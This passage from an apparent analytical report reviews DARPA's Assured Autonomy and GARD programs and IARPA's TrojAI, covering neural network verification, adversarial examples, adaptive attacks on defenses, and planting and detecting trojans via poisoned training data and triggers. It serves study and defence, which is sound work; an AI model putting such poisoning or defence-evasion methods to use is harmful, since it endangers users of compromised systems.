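DARPA also tried the methods on a small real aircraft. *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (DARPA, 2020) describes the aircraft detecting an obstacle while taxiing and steering around it. When its camera view became noisy or obscured, it stopped until it could continue safely. In another demonstration on Boeing's system, Collins Aerospace simulated a defect in the learned component, and the monitor intervened. DARPA does not report how many trials, failures or false alarms the aircraft had, so the test shows that the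 parts can work together but not how reliably.

Teams tested other tools on an Army ground vehicle and an undersea vehicle. DARPA's main result for the undersea vehicle was that it finished its inspection in much less time and with much less energy, which shows improved performance but not safety.

### What a verifier can prove

Fremont and colleagues searched for failures, and a search that finds none doesn't prove that there are none. A neural network verifier attempts the proof. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, define the task as proving a statement of this form, or finding an input that makes it false:

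for every input x in a chosen range, the network's output for x meets the requirement

For an image classifier, the range might contain every picture that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, and the requirement might be that the label stays the same. Another standard example is ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. One requirement is that when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network never ranks a strong left or strong right turn as the worst option.

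A toy network shows how verifiers work. It has one input, x, between 0 and 1. One unit outputs x, another outputs 1 − x, and the network adds the two. Suppose we want to prove that the total never exceeds 1.5. A quick method tracks the range of each unit separately. Each can reach 1, so the method proves only that the total is at most 2, although it is always 1. The verifier therefore splits the range of x in half. When x is between 0 and 0.5, the first unit is at most 0.5 and the second at most 1, so the total is at most 1.5. The other half gives the same limit, which proves the statement for the whole range.

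The best current tools combine these two steps, which researchers call bound propagation and branch and bound. A large network may need an enormous number of splits. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the verification problem is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. Verifiers for large networks therefore often use approximations that never prove a false statement but may fail to prove a true one.

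A proof also covers only the network. Johnson, in *ARCH-COMP21 AINNCS*, distinguishes tests of networks alone from tests of a network together with the machine it controls. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), which analyzes TaxiNet together with the taxiing aircraft, points out that the aircraft can reach an unsafe position even if every position the network reports is in the safe range.

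### Where the proofs run out

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the most recent comparison of verifiers. Organizers ran 13 tools on 30 benchmarks containing 3,618 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved about 94% of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

That rate overstates how close verification is to everyday use. The largest network had 138 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, and its benchmark was already in the 2022 competition. Many of the others were far smaller. The two image-classifying transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters each and correctly labeled only about 60% of ordinary test images. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a faster way to calculate limits on the outputs of networks with up to 13.6 million neurons, but these limits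 prove that a network meets a requirement only if they are tight enough.

The tools can fail even on networks trained specifically to be provably robust. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organizers, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems from six such image classifiers, allowing 1,000 seconds for each. It ran out of time on 5% of them, and on 14% for the worst network. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, the best network was provably correct for only 66% of images when each pixel could change by 2/255 of its range, and the best figure for changes of 8/255 was 35%.

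Text is even harder to verify. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that the number of possible inputs to a language model grows exponentially with input length. A vocabulary of 50,000 words or word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten. No verifier can check them one at a time, so a proof has to cover a restricted set of texts that can be described mathematically.

Runway images pose a similar problem, because nobody can write a formula that describes every picture a wing camera might take. One benchmark in the 2026 competition avoids this by replacing the camera with a second network that generates runway images from four numbers: the aircraft's position, its heading and two that represent the surroundings. Verifiers can handle four numbers, but the resulting proof applies only to images the generator can make, so it is conditional evidence too.

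The verifiers themselves make mistakes. In 2026 the organizers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and one from the winner. Another tool, Agate, gave 955 such answers, which its developer blamed partly on a last-minute bug. The organizers want to eventually require tools to supply proofs, so that others can check an answer without trusting the tool.

### Did the program establish a community?

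*Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* credits the program with establishing a "community of researchers and practitioners in AI safety". As evidence, it lists workshops, a neural network verification competition, publications, international collaborations and CPS-VO, an online platform where the program released its tools.

According to VNN20 (2020), the workshop that hosted the first competition, Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University and Changliu Liu of Carnegie Mellon organized it. They planned to model it on ARCH-COMP, an existing contest for verifying control systems. By 2019 ARCH-COMP already had a category for systems with neural network controllers, and the Assured Autonomy program's website lists *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* among its publications.

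Johnson had a direct link to the program. It funded a team at Vanderbilt, and *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) acknowledges an Assured Autonomy contract for part of the underlying research. Neema also became a professor at Vanderbilt in August 2020, two years before leaving DARPA, according to DARPA's *Dr. Sandeep Neema*. The program helped to pay at least one of the competition's founders, but it did not run the competition the way DARPA and NIST ran the speech evaluations.

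It also doesn't seem to have paid for the contest itself. In 2020 the teams used their own computers. A gift from the Lu Jin Family Foundation supported the 2022 competition, and a laboratory at ETH Zurich paid for the teams' test runs that year, according to Brix and colleagues. In 2026 two companies, SafeIntelligence and MathWorks, paid for the computing. The organizers' research still has some DARPA funding through a later program that Neema also conceived, along with grants from the Air Force, the National Science Foundation and the German Research Foundation.

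Most entrants have no obvious connection to Assured Autonomy. Of the eleven groups that submitted tools in 2026, six were based in Australia, Britain, France, Germany or India, and only Vanderbilt's was among the program's main teams. This is good evidence that people join without the program's money and that the work has outlasted the program. But the contest has not grown much, with eight teams in 2020, twelve in 2021, and eleven in both 2022 and 2026. AI may now make it easier to enter. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used an AI programming tool, Claude Code, to build the 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months, and it came within 3% of the winner's score.

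The researchers were also working on AI verification and meeting about it before the program could have had much effect. Johnson dates his own work on verifying AI to about 2016. In 2017, before any of DARPA's teams had started, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, the verifier that introduced the ACAS Xu requirements. Katz co-chaired the workshop announced in FoMLAS (2019), which was already the second in its series. Johnson and Liu both had papers at an earlier meeting, AAAI's *Verification of Neural Networks (VNN19)* (2019). Clark Barrett, a co-author of Reluplex, helped open that meeting. His university, Stanford, was on the Collins Aerospace team.

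Some competition would therefore probably have appeared without DARPA, since organizers had a model to copy and the people involved were already meeting. The program may well have sped up the work by funding several of those groups at once and giving them realistic vehicles. The claim to have established a community "in AI safety" is much too broad. Researchers were already working under that name on problems such as systems that exploit flaws in their stated goals, and most of that work has little to do with certifying vehicles.

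### The phrase after 2017

The term "assured autonomy" spread beyond DARPA. Johns Hopkins University founded an Institute for Assured Autonomy, and the Computing Community Consortium, which helps American computer scientists set research priorities, held a workshop under the name. Notes from the workshop, published by the consortium's parent body, CRA (2020), mention DARPA's program as one example of defense work on the subject and list two industry standards for autonomous systems. In March 2023, six months after Neema left DARPA, a committee of the National Academies (2023) invited him to brief it on the program.

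The phrase "assured autonomy" is harder to trace to DARPA than "explainable AI". Both words are common in engineering, and other people arrived at similar names at almost the same time. The Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, has funded the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme since 2018. A large grant takes time to arrange, so York is unlikely to have taken the idea from DARPA's August 2017 announcement.

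Much of the subject was older than either name. Neema's slides quote a 2015 Defense Department strategy that called full testing of autonomous systems increasingly infeasible. In slides from the consortium's meeting, Redfield (2019) describes 26 challenges in verifying autonomous systems that researchers had identified by 2014, and adds that new challenges were appearing faster than old ones were being solved. Denney and Pai, who built the taxiing monitor with Asaadi, had proposed "dynamic safety cases" with Ibrahim Habli of York in 2015, before joining the program. The program's third technical area took up that idea.

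Nobody seems to have counted papers on assured autonomy year by year, as researchers have for explainable AI, but titles give a rough indication that the older vocabulary survived. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the established term for monitors that keep a system within safe limits, and at least six of the works it cites have a version of that term in their titles. Two of the six, one on aircraft taxiing and one on a later flight test, are by the Collins Aerospace team and its partners. The program funded that team, so its preference for "run-time assurance" in its own papers suggests that DARPA's phrase had not displaced the older term.

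"Learning-enabled", the program's word for systems with learned parts, may have been more useful to researchers because they lacked a term for such systems. It appears in the titles of the 2023 paper on TaxiNet's assumptions and the paper by the program's most direct critics.

### Fitting the methods into engineering

*A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) acknowledges that the program advanced formal methods and run-time monitoring. But it argues that nobody can systematically identify the remaining gaps until researchers work out how such methods fit into systems engineering, the process of designing, buying, testing and maintaining a whole vehicle. For example, an official deciding whether to buy a drone needs to know which tests to require and what risks remain, and a collection of separate tools doesn't provide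 that information.

Ellis and colleagues made a first attempt at a solution by sorting existing techniques according to the stage at which an organization would use them. They placed formal proof and safer training methods in development, automated test generation in acquisition, and monitors in the period after delivery. They concluded from the number of references in each group that most research concerns development and that the later stages need more. That evidence is weak, since a different choice of papers could change the balance, and they call the mapping preliminary.

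The program had anticipated part of the objection. Neema's plan required design-time teams to explain how their tools would connect to existing engineering software, and made the assurance-case teams responsible for combining everyone's evidence. Vanderbilt built a set of linked tools for modeling, data collection, training and verification. These measures connected the program's methods to one another more than to the rules that regulators and military buyers apply. Collins Aerospace itself identified this obstacle in civil aviation, where certifiers expect engineers to specify and verify a component's behavior completely before it flies, which continual assurance by definition does not do.

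In 2023, Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a report on using formal methods to support the approval of learned components. Collins also contributed a benchmark to the verification competition, consisting of networks that estimate the remaining working life of an aircraft part. It said it wanted to bring the people who build verifiers closer to the aerospace industry. The networks have at most 262,000 parameters and do not steer the aircraft, so they are a more realistic first candidate for certification than a camera system that guides an aircraft down a runway.

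## Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception: joining a field that already existed

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception program (GARD) paid researchers to protect AI systems from "adversarial examples", which are inputs altered to fool them. DARPA planned to start work in December 2019 and ended the program in 2024. Before it began, academic researchers had spent years publishing such attacks and defenses against them, and they were already arguing about how to test the defenses. GARD therefore joined an existing field, but it may have changed how the field works, especially if other researchers adopted its tests.

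### A weakness with its own literature

The change in an adversarial example may be too small for a person to notice, or it may look like harmless clutter. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which launched the program, gives a much-cited case in which changes to a stop sign led a self-driving car's software to read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, though a human driver would still have seen a stop sign.

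Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, trace this research back to 2004 and cite two papers from 2013 for the modern idea of an adversarial example. Bruce Draper, GARD's second manager, told the Open Source Initiative that the first papers appeared around 2015, which is too late by either date. By 2018, one machine learning conference alone, ICLR, was accepting about a dozen papers on defenses. Within about three years, the literature had passed 3,000 papers, according to Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*.

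DARPA knew it was joining the field late. In its call for proposals, it described the field as "rapidly proliferating" and noted that researchers had already proposed dozens of attacks and defenses. It also said that attackers were ahead in an arms race with defenders and that the field was growing pessimistic. Six days earlier, the program's first manager, Hava Siegelmann, had said that "we've rushed ahead, paying little attention to vulnerabilities". That was a fair criticism of organizations putting machine learning into products, but not of the researchers already working on attacks and defenses.

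The program did not rename the field either. DARPA itself used the term "adversarial AI", and in 2026 researchers still use "adversarial" rather than "deception", the word in the program's title.

### Training for the worst case

Calling a model robust means little without a threat model, which is what researchers call a statement of what the model is robust against. Carlini and colleagues say it should cover the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. One example is an attacker who wants the model to give any wrong label, knows everything about how the model works, and can change each pixel of a picture by at most 8/255 of its range.

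Cryptographers have also assumed since the nineteenth century that the attacker knows everything, because designs leak, and a defense that depends on secrecy fails when they do. The limit on pixel changes is less realistic, since someone who wants to fool a car can put a sticker on a sign. Carlini and colleagues admit this, but defend the limit because it is precise enough to test, and because a model that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

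The best-known defense builds the threat model into training. Training normally reduces a network's "loss", a measure of how wrong its answers are on the training examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed reducing the worst loss that an attacker could cause:

minimize over θ: the average over examples (x, y) of [ the maximum of loss(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ no larger than ε ]

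Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, x for a picture, y for its correct label, δ for the attacker's change and ε for the limit on that change. Suppose a network's loss on a picture of a cat is 0.1, and the permitted changes can raise it to as much as 2.0. Ordinary training tries to reduce the 0.1, which is already small. Under the new objective, the computer finds an altered picture with a loss at or near 2.0 and adjusts the network until it recognizes that picture as a cat too.

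This approach is called adversarial training. If the worst loss is small, no permitted change can fool the network, whatever the attack. In practice, the computer searches for the worst case but may miss it, so the guarantee is only as good as the search. Mądry and colleagues tested their networks against attackers with full knowledge of the networks. Accuracy under attack stayed above 89% on handwritten digits, but was 46% on the small pictures of CIFAR-10. An ordinary network gets about 95% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures right and almost none under attack.

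DARPA called this a promising defense and named it as a possible baseline for GARD's teams to beat. But it noted that training was slow, because the computer has to look for harmful changes as it trains. A more serious problem, in DARPA's view, was that the defense protects only against the kind of change its designers chose in advance. Partly for this reason, GARD called for defenses that work against broad classes of attack.

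### Why the lowest score counts

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model gets right under every change the threat model permits. Testers cannot check every permitted change to an image, so they run an attack and count the images the model still gets right. This count gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack might have fooled the model on more images.

In a hypothetical example, a defended model labels 950 of 1,000 unaltered pictures correctly (95%). Its developers test it with a standard attack from earlier papers, and it gets 620 right (62%). Then someone studies the defense and designs an attack for it within the same limit on pixel changes, and the model gets only 90 right (9%). The model's robust accuracy is therefore at most 9%, and the 62% shows only that the first attack was weak. Robust accuracy could be even lower. If the standard attack fooled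 the model on 10 of the 90 pictures it labeled correctly under the new attack, it withstood both attacks on only 80 pictures, or 8%.

Whether this model passed GARD's tests would have depended on the attack used. The tests measured the share of lost accuracy that a defense restores. If an undefended version also scored 95% without an attack but 0% under either attack, the defense would score 0.65 on the standard attack, more than twice the first-phase target of 0.3, but would fail on the tailored attack with a score of 0.09.

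Random testing is no substitute for testing against an attacker, who does not choose inputs at random. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in a billion trials.

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of a particular defense. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed how much difference this knowledge makes in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Of the nine ICLR 2018 defense papers they examined, seven relied on disrupting the information that standard attacks use, without making the models much more robust. They defeated six of the seven defenses completely and one partially. One of the papers had dismissed a stronger test as "computationally impossible" and reported 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack it included. Accuracy fell to zero when Athalye and colleagues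 ran a stronger test. Adversarial training was one of the two approaches whose claims survived.

In February 2019, Carlini and eight colleagues at Google, MIT and the University of Tübingen turned such lessons into a checklist. Their main advice was that people who propose a defense should try as hard as they can to break it. Outsiders rarely checked defenses, and only about one paper re-tested older defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. The group also left the checklist open for others to revise.

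The advice spread quickly but didn't solve the problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimated that almost no defense papers included adaptive attacks in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by early 2020. They then tested thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences and showed that every one was weaker than reported. One defense's accuracy under attack dropped from 55% to 37%, and another's dropped to zero. They shared the results with all thirteen teams, and twelve confirmed them. The sample wasn't random, because they had picked defenses that illustrated different ideas, but they didn't choose them by outcome. They attributed the inflated results to researchers reusing adaptive attacks from earlier papers without adapting them to the new defense.

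### What GARD tried to add

Siegelmann left DARPA unexpectedly, and Draper, a computer vision professor at Colorado State University, took over shortly before work began. Draper said the program had about 15 partners. Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research built the shared tools. Universities developed most of the defenses, though Intel led a four-year project with Georgia Tech. Intel's team, under Jason Martin, tried to make object-detection software harder to fool by using consistency across space, time and meaning.

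The program's plans for theory, defenses and a testbed were most distinctive in the range of situations DARPA wanted to cover. Most existing research dealt with still images and with attackers who could edit the digital file directly. GARD's defense teams had to handle audio or video as well, and the evaluator would run at least one physical-world test in each phase. DARPA said that the literature contained no physical attacks on audio systems. Teams could also study corrupted training data, which overlaps with the planted trojans that IARPA's TrojAI program addressed.

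In other respects the plan was less demanding than the academic norms. DARPA said the program would rely entirely on published attacks, and it ruled out developing new ones to advance a team's research. The testbed team could adapt published attacks to suit a scenario. But an adaptive attack is designed for a particular defense, so none could have been published for a defense that a team had just invented. DARPA also listed attacks with full knowledge of the model among the harder conditions for the last phase, whereas Athalye and colleagues had treated such knowledge as the starting point.

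These rules were a plan from 2019, and the teams may have tested more strictly in practice. The materials they later released suggest that at least some teams understood the problem well.

The theory made less progress than DARPA wanted. About a year before the program ended, Draper told the Open Source Initiative that practice was still ahead of theory and that "there's still a long way to go". He compared the situation with encryption, where the length of a key indicates how much security it provides. Nobody had an equivalent measure for AI models. Draper also expected attackers and defenders to keep overtaking each other, a more modest expectation than the program's title suggests.

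### Four things to download

In December 2021 the program released its tools to the public. In the announcement, DARPA (2021) said that there were few methods for testing defenses and that the existing ones lacked "rigor and sophistication". This was a reasonable description of work on physical attacks and sound, but for image classifiers it left out the checklist, which was almost three years old, and RobustBench, a public ranking that already covered more than 120 evaluations.

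The central tool was Armory, a testbed from Two Six Technologies. It tests a defense against known attacks in set scenarios, such as an attack on an object detector, and lets the user change the conditions and repeat the test. Draper intended it for people who evaluate AI systems, including systems their organization has bought. A buyer could use it to judge how much risk a product carries before using it for a safety-critical task.

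Armory depends heavily on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library of attacks and defenses for people who build models. IBM created ART before GARD began, and GARD paid for additions such as datasets and evaluation methods. Draper said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* that GARD "made it better".

APRICOT is a dataset for studying adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that can make software overlook or misidentify objects in a camera's view. Physical tests are hard to repeat because the light, distance and angle change every time. A shared dataset lets different teams test their detectors under the same conditions.

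Google Research supplied a self-study course built around "test dummies", defenses with known faults that are each based on an idea researchers often try. Students practice evaluating these defenses and learn why they fail. The course taught the lesson of the academic papers from 2018 to 2020, and Draper said it was meant to help GARD's own community avoid common mistakes.

The program then wound down. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025. In March 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran the program, said that some of its tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. That office, formed in 2022, helps the whole Defense Department adopt AI and could adapt the tools to military needs.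 Turek did not say which military systems, if any, were using them.

### Who set the rules for testing?

The dates suggest that academics, rather than GARD, drove the shift to adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that nearly all new defense papers included adaptive attacks by February 2020, about two months after GARD's planned start. The program could not have caused a change that was almost complete before its teams had published anything. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits the paper by Tramèr and colleagues with codifying the guidelines, and says that this high standard greatly reduced the number of weak defenses that attract attention.

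For everyday comparisons, researchers adopted RobustBench. Its public leaderboard makes it closer to the common task method than Armory is. The organizers test each model with a set of four attacks called AutoAttack instead of relying on its developers' tests. They exclude three types of defense that tend to block standard attacks without making a model more robust. They also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks and list the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model. The test images are public, so RobustBench lacks the safeguard of hidden test data that DARPA's speech evaluations had.

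Tramèr and colleagues had warned that no automated tool could replace an attack designed by hand. AutoAttack's developers had tried it on four of the same thirteen defenses, and on two of them it succeeded only partly, while the hand-designed attacks succeeded completely. RobustBench's rules are a sensible compromise, though they leave out some unusual defenses that might work.

*VanillaBench* (2026), a newer benchmark that measures how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose, calls RobustBench the most widely used standard test of adversarial robustness. Croce and colleagues listed ART but not Armory in their survey of existing software, although Armory's first version had come out in February 2020.

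Public records show little use of Armory outside the program. According to *armory-testbed* on Ecosyste.ms, an open-source software tracker, Armory had 183 stars, which work like bookmarks, and 66 forks, which are copies made to modify the code, by August 2025. Although the program's web page, DARPA's *GARD*, has a note for researchers to "check back often for updates", Armory's last release was in November 2023, and nobody had changed its code since January 2024.

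Two Six had begun a replacement, Armory Library, in August 2023. In mid-2025, the Ecosyste.ms page *armory-library* listed 18 stars and 61 downloads in a month. Three people had contributed code in the previous year, at least two of them from Two Six. Almost all the reported problems and proposed changes came from people already working on the project.

These numbers don't include any use inside the Pentagon, where people might copy the software once and never report a problem in public. Even so, Draper had hoped for an "active international open-source community" that would carry on without DARPA's money, and there is no sign of one around Armory. ART has done better: Draper said a Linux Foundation body for open-source AI had promoted it to a graduated project because of its activity and growing number of users. GARD probably deserves some credit for that, but ART already had IBM's backing.

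### Did the rule-makers have program money?

GARD did not fund the earliest work. Athalye and colleagues thanked the National Science Foundation (NSF), Qualcomm and the Hewlett Foundation. The 2019 checklist names no funder, and its latest revision is dated six days after DARPA asked for proposals, so GARD could not have paid for it. RobustBench's organizers list German funders, the NSF, the US Army and the US Navy, but not DARPA.

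GARD's role in the 2020 paper on the thirteen defenses is harder to determine. One of its four authors, Aleksander Mądry, had a DARPA contract whose number dates it to fiscal 2020, when GARD was due to start. The acknowledgement doesn't name a program, so the contract may or may not have been part of GARD. Another author had an IARPA contract. But Mądry and two of the other authors had already helped write the checklist, so they did not need GARD's money to develop the method.

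The two groups later overlapped more. Google, where Carlini worked, joined the program, and Turek said Google's researchers had helped create some of its algorithms. *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (2023), from the laboratory of checklist co-author Nicolas Papernot, lists GARD among its sponsors, along with Amazon, Apple, Intel, Meta and several Canadian funders. GARD therefore supported people who had already shaped the field. It may have helped them do more, but with so many other sponsors, they would probably have continued without it.

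### Where defenses stand

Robust image classifiers have improved slowly. On CIFAR-10, the best accuracy against attacks that change each pixel by at most 8/255 rose from 46% in 2017 to about 66.6% for the top model on RobustBench in 2021. If an ordinary network scores 95% normally and 0% under attack, that model restores about 70% of the lost accuracy, roughly GARD's target for its second phase. The final target was to restore 95%. GARD also wanted results on much larger datasets and many kinds of attack, whereas this model had to withstand only one kind of change to small images.

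The same model classified 92.2% of unaltered pictures correctly, slightly fewer than an ordinary network. Some theorists argue that this loss is unavoidable, and others think better training can remove it. *VanillaBench* reports that recent robust models have narrowed the accuracy gap with ordinary ones, but that it is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 categories. A company that rarely expects an attack has little reason to accept more everyday mistakes, which may be one reason robust models have not become the default. Adversarial training is still one of the few defenses that have kept an advantage under adaptive testing.

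Language models are harder to fit into this framework. GARD treated text as optional, and Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019 that defenses designed for images often transfer poorly to language, because words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while rewording the whole sentence can preserve it, so text has no simple equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes.

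Attackers who want a chatbot to ignore its safety rules also do not need to keep their changes small or hidden. A tester must first decide which requests the model should refuse and what counts as a failure, and two developers may decide differently. Adaptive testing still applies, since a filter that stops every known trick may fail against someone who has studied it. DARPA has since turned to attacks on military AI systems in a separate program, SABER.

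## IARPA's TrojAI program: trojan detection as a research category

IARPA's TrojAI program, short for "Trojans in Artificial Intelligence", paid research teams to work out whether someone had hidden harmful behavior in a finished AI model. The teams worked from 2020 to the end of 2024, overlapping with DARPA's robustness program. A trojan is a weakness that an attacker deliberately puts in a model, unlike the accidental weaknesses that adversarial examples exploit. The testers planted the trojans themselves and so knew the correct answer for every model, which let TrojAI follow the common task method more closely than DARPA's programs on explanation, autonomy and deception did.

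### A sticky note on a stop sign

NIST's *TrojAI* (2019) gives the example of a model that reads traffic signs. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data and labels each one "speed limit sign". The trained model still reads ordinary signs correctly, so the usual tests don't detect the tampering. But anyone who knows about the yellow square, which is called the trigger, can make a self-driving car run a stop sign by putting a yellow sticky note on the sign. A trigger can also be something that already exists in the world. In an example from IARPA's *TrojAI*, a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians classifies anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

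A TrojAI detector is software that receives a finished model and returns the probability that the model contains a trojan. It may also receive some ordinary inputs, but none that contain the trigger. IARPA chose this setup because organizations often buy or download models and can't inspect their training data. Trying triggers one by one would be hopeless, since a trigger could be almost any pattern, word or phrase.

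### What existed before the announcement

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) lists a 2013 paper by Geigel among the first demonstrations of trojans in neural networks. TrojAI's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), starts the history with *BadNets* (2017). *BadNets* described image classifiers that did well on test data but made mistakes, such as misreading a stop sign, when a simple visual trigger appeared. The hidden behavior could survive retraining for a different task, which matters because developers often adapt downloaded models. In 2018 another team planted trojans without access to the original training data, and *Poison Frogs!* showed that an attacker could poison a dataset with examples that each look normal.

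Defenses were also appearing. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) removed the parts of a network that seemed to serve only the trojan. *Neural Cleanse* (2019) came closest to the task IARPA would set. For each label a model can give, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model apply that label to any picture. If the pattern has to cover a third of the picture for nine labels out of ten, but a tiny square is enough for "speed limit sign", the square is probably a planted trigger.

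IARPA held its first meeting for prospective bidders in February 2019 and published its announcement on May 2. By then researchers had demonstrated the trojan attack and several defenses, but Reese and colleagues describe the literature as "in its infancy". It was certainly much smaller than the literature on adversarial examples that DARPA's robustness program joined, so TrojAI had more room to shape its field.

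TrojAI had less influence on the vocabulary. Both "trojan" and "backdoor" were in use before the program, and IARPA treats them as synonyms. Of the first 22 works on these attacks in Reese and colleagues' reference list, 16 have a form of "backdoor" in the title and only two have a form of "trojan". The sample is small, but Reese and colleagues had good reason to favor the program's word. "Trojan" has been more successful in the names of competitions, including public challenges in 2022 and 2023. Yearly counts of both words would show whether TrojAI made "trojan" more common in papers.

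### Nineteen thousand models

TrojAI ran in rounds, each built around one kind of model. The first, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered language, object detection, agents that learn by trial and error, malware detection and, in 2024, large language models. NIST and the other evaluators trained 19,264 models for these rounds, about half of them with trojans. The models ranged in size from a few layers to 9 billion parameters.

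In most rounds the evaluators divided the models into three sets. They published the training set for teams to develop detectors on and kept the other two secret. They used the test set for the official scores and the "holdout" set to check whether teams were fitting their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

Each team packaged its detector in a container, a file that bundles a program with the other software it needs, and uploaded it to Google Drive. NIST's system checked there for new submissions about every ten minutes, ran each detector on the secret models with no network connection, and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Teams without a contract could also enter. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) described this arrangement in the program's first year.

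NIST withheld the test models from the teams because people might otherwise have found the trojans by inspection, and IARPA wanted software that worked without human help. Sharing the models would have made much of this engineering unnecessary.

Suitable models were also hard to build, because a badly trained model that keeps confusing two signs can look like a trojaned one, and an adversarial example can have the same effect as a trigger. The evaluators therefore tried to make their models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, but false alarms remained a problem throughout the program.

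### Scoring a detector

NIST first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. Teams soon learned to keep their detectors' probabilities away from 0 and 1, which improved their scores without finding more trojans. The program later switched to ROC-AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which Mazeika and colleagues explain is the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one.

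Suppose a detector gives three trojaned models scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean models scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each trojaned model with each clean one makes nine pairs. The trojaned models that scored 0.9 and 0.6 rank above all three clean models, which makes six correct pairs. The one that scored 0.4 ranks above two clean models but below the one that scored 0.5. So:

ROC-AUC = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs = 8 / 9 ≈ 0.89

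A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5. Dividing all six scores by ten would not change the result, so teams no longer gained anything by adjusting their probabilities.

Someone deciding whether to use a model needs more than a ranking, because trojans are presumably far rarer in practice than in NIST's tests. Among 50 trojaned and 50 clean models, a detector that catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones would flag 45 trojaned models and 5 clean ones, so 90% of its alarms would be correct. If only one of 1,000 downloaded models had a trojan, the same detector would flag about 100 clean models and probably the trojaned one, so about 99% of its alarms would be false.

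Nobody knows what proportion of models in real-world use contain trojans. Reese and colleagues report that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild", and that scans of public model collections with TrojAI's methods found no coordinated attacks. This is only mildly reassuring, since the scans could have missed trojans unlike those the detectors were built to find.

### Looking for a trojan in the weights

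Two approaches came to dominate the program. One was weight analysis, which examines a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and can work without running the model. A team at the University of California, San Diego, for example, looked at the last layer of image classifiers, which has one row of weights for each label. The attacker's chosen label has to fit any picture that contains the trigger, rather than the narrow range of pictures a label normally fits, so its weights tend to add up to an unusually large total. A standard outlier test can pick out that row.

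Other teams computed many statistics about the weights of models known to be clean or trojaned, then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. One simple detector of this kind reached a ROC-AUC of 0.96 on an object detection round in August 2022 and 0.99 on an image round the next month. On the February 2023 object detection round, which had more varied models and data, none of its seven versions scored above 0.56, while the best competing detector scored 0.93.

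Part of the difficulty is that the units in a network have no natural order. Two networks trained from different random starting points can do the same job with their units in different orders, so the hundredth weight in one may not correspond to the hundredth in the other. Sorting the weights by value before comparing them raised the detector's score from 0.54 to 0.87 on networks that classify handwritten digits. But sorting also discards information about where each weight was, and it lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.80 on one group of image networks from the September 2022 round, whose units were already aligned.

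Weight analysis is fast, but it works less well on larger models because a trojan's traces become faint among billions of weights. A large network trained for a simple task also has spare capacity that can hide a trojan. Training the classifier requires similar models already known to be clean or trojaned, which a buyer with a single unfamiliar model may not have. Even when the classifier correctly flags a model, it gives only a probability and doesn't identify a trigger to test.

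### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion builds on the idea behind *Neural Cleanse*. The software runs the model, changes an input little by little, and looks for a small change that reliably produces one particular output. If it finds such a change, a person can test the suspected trigger on the model.

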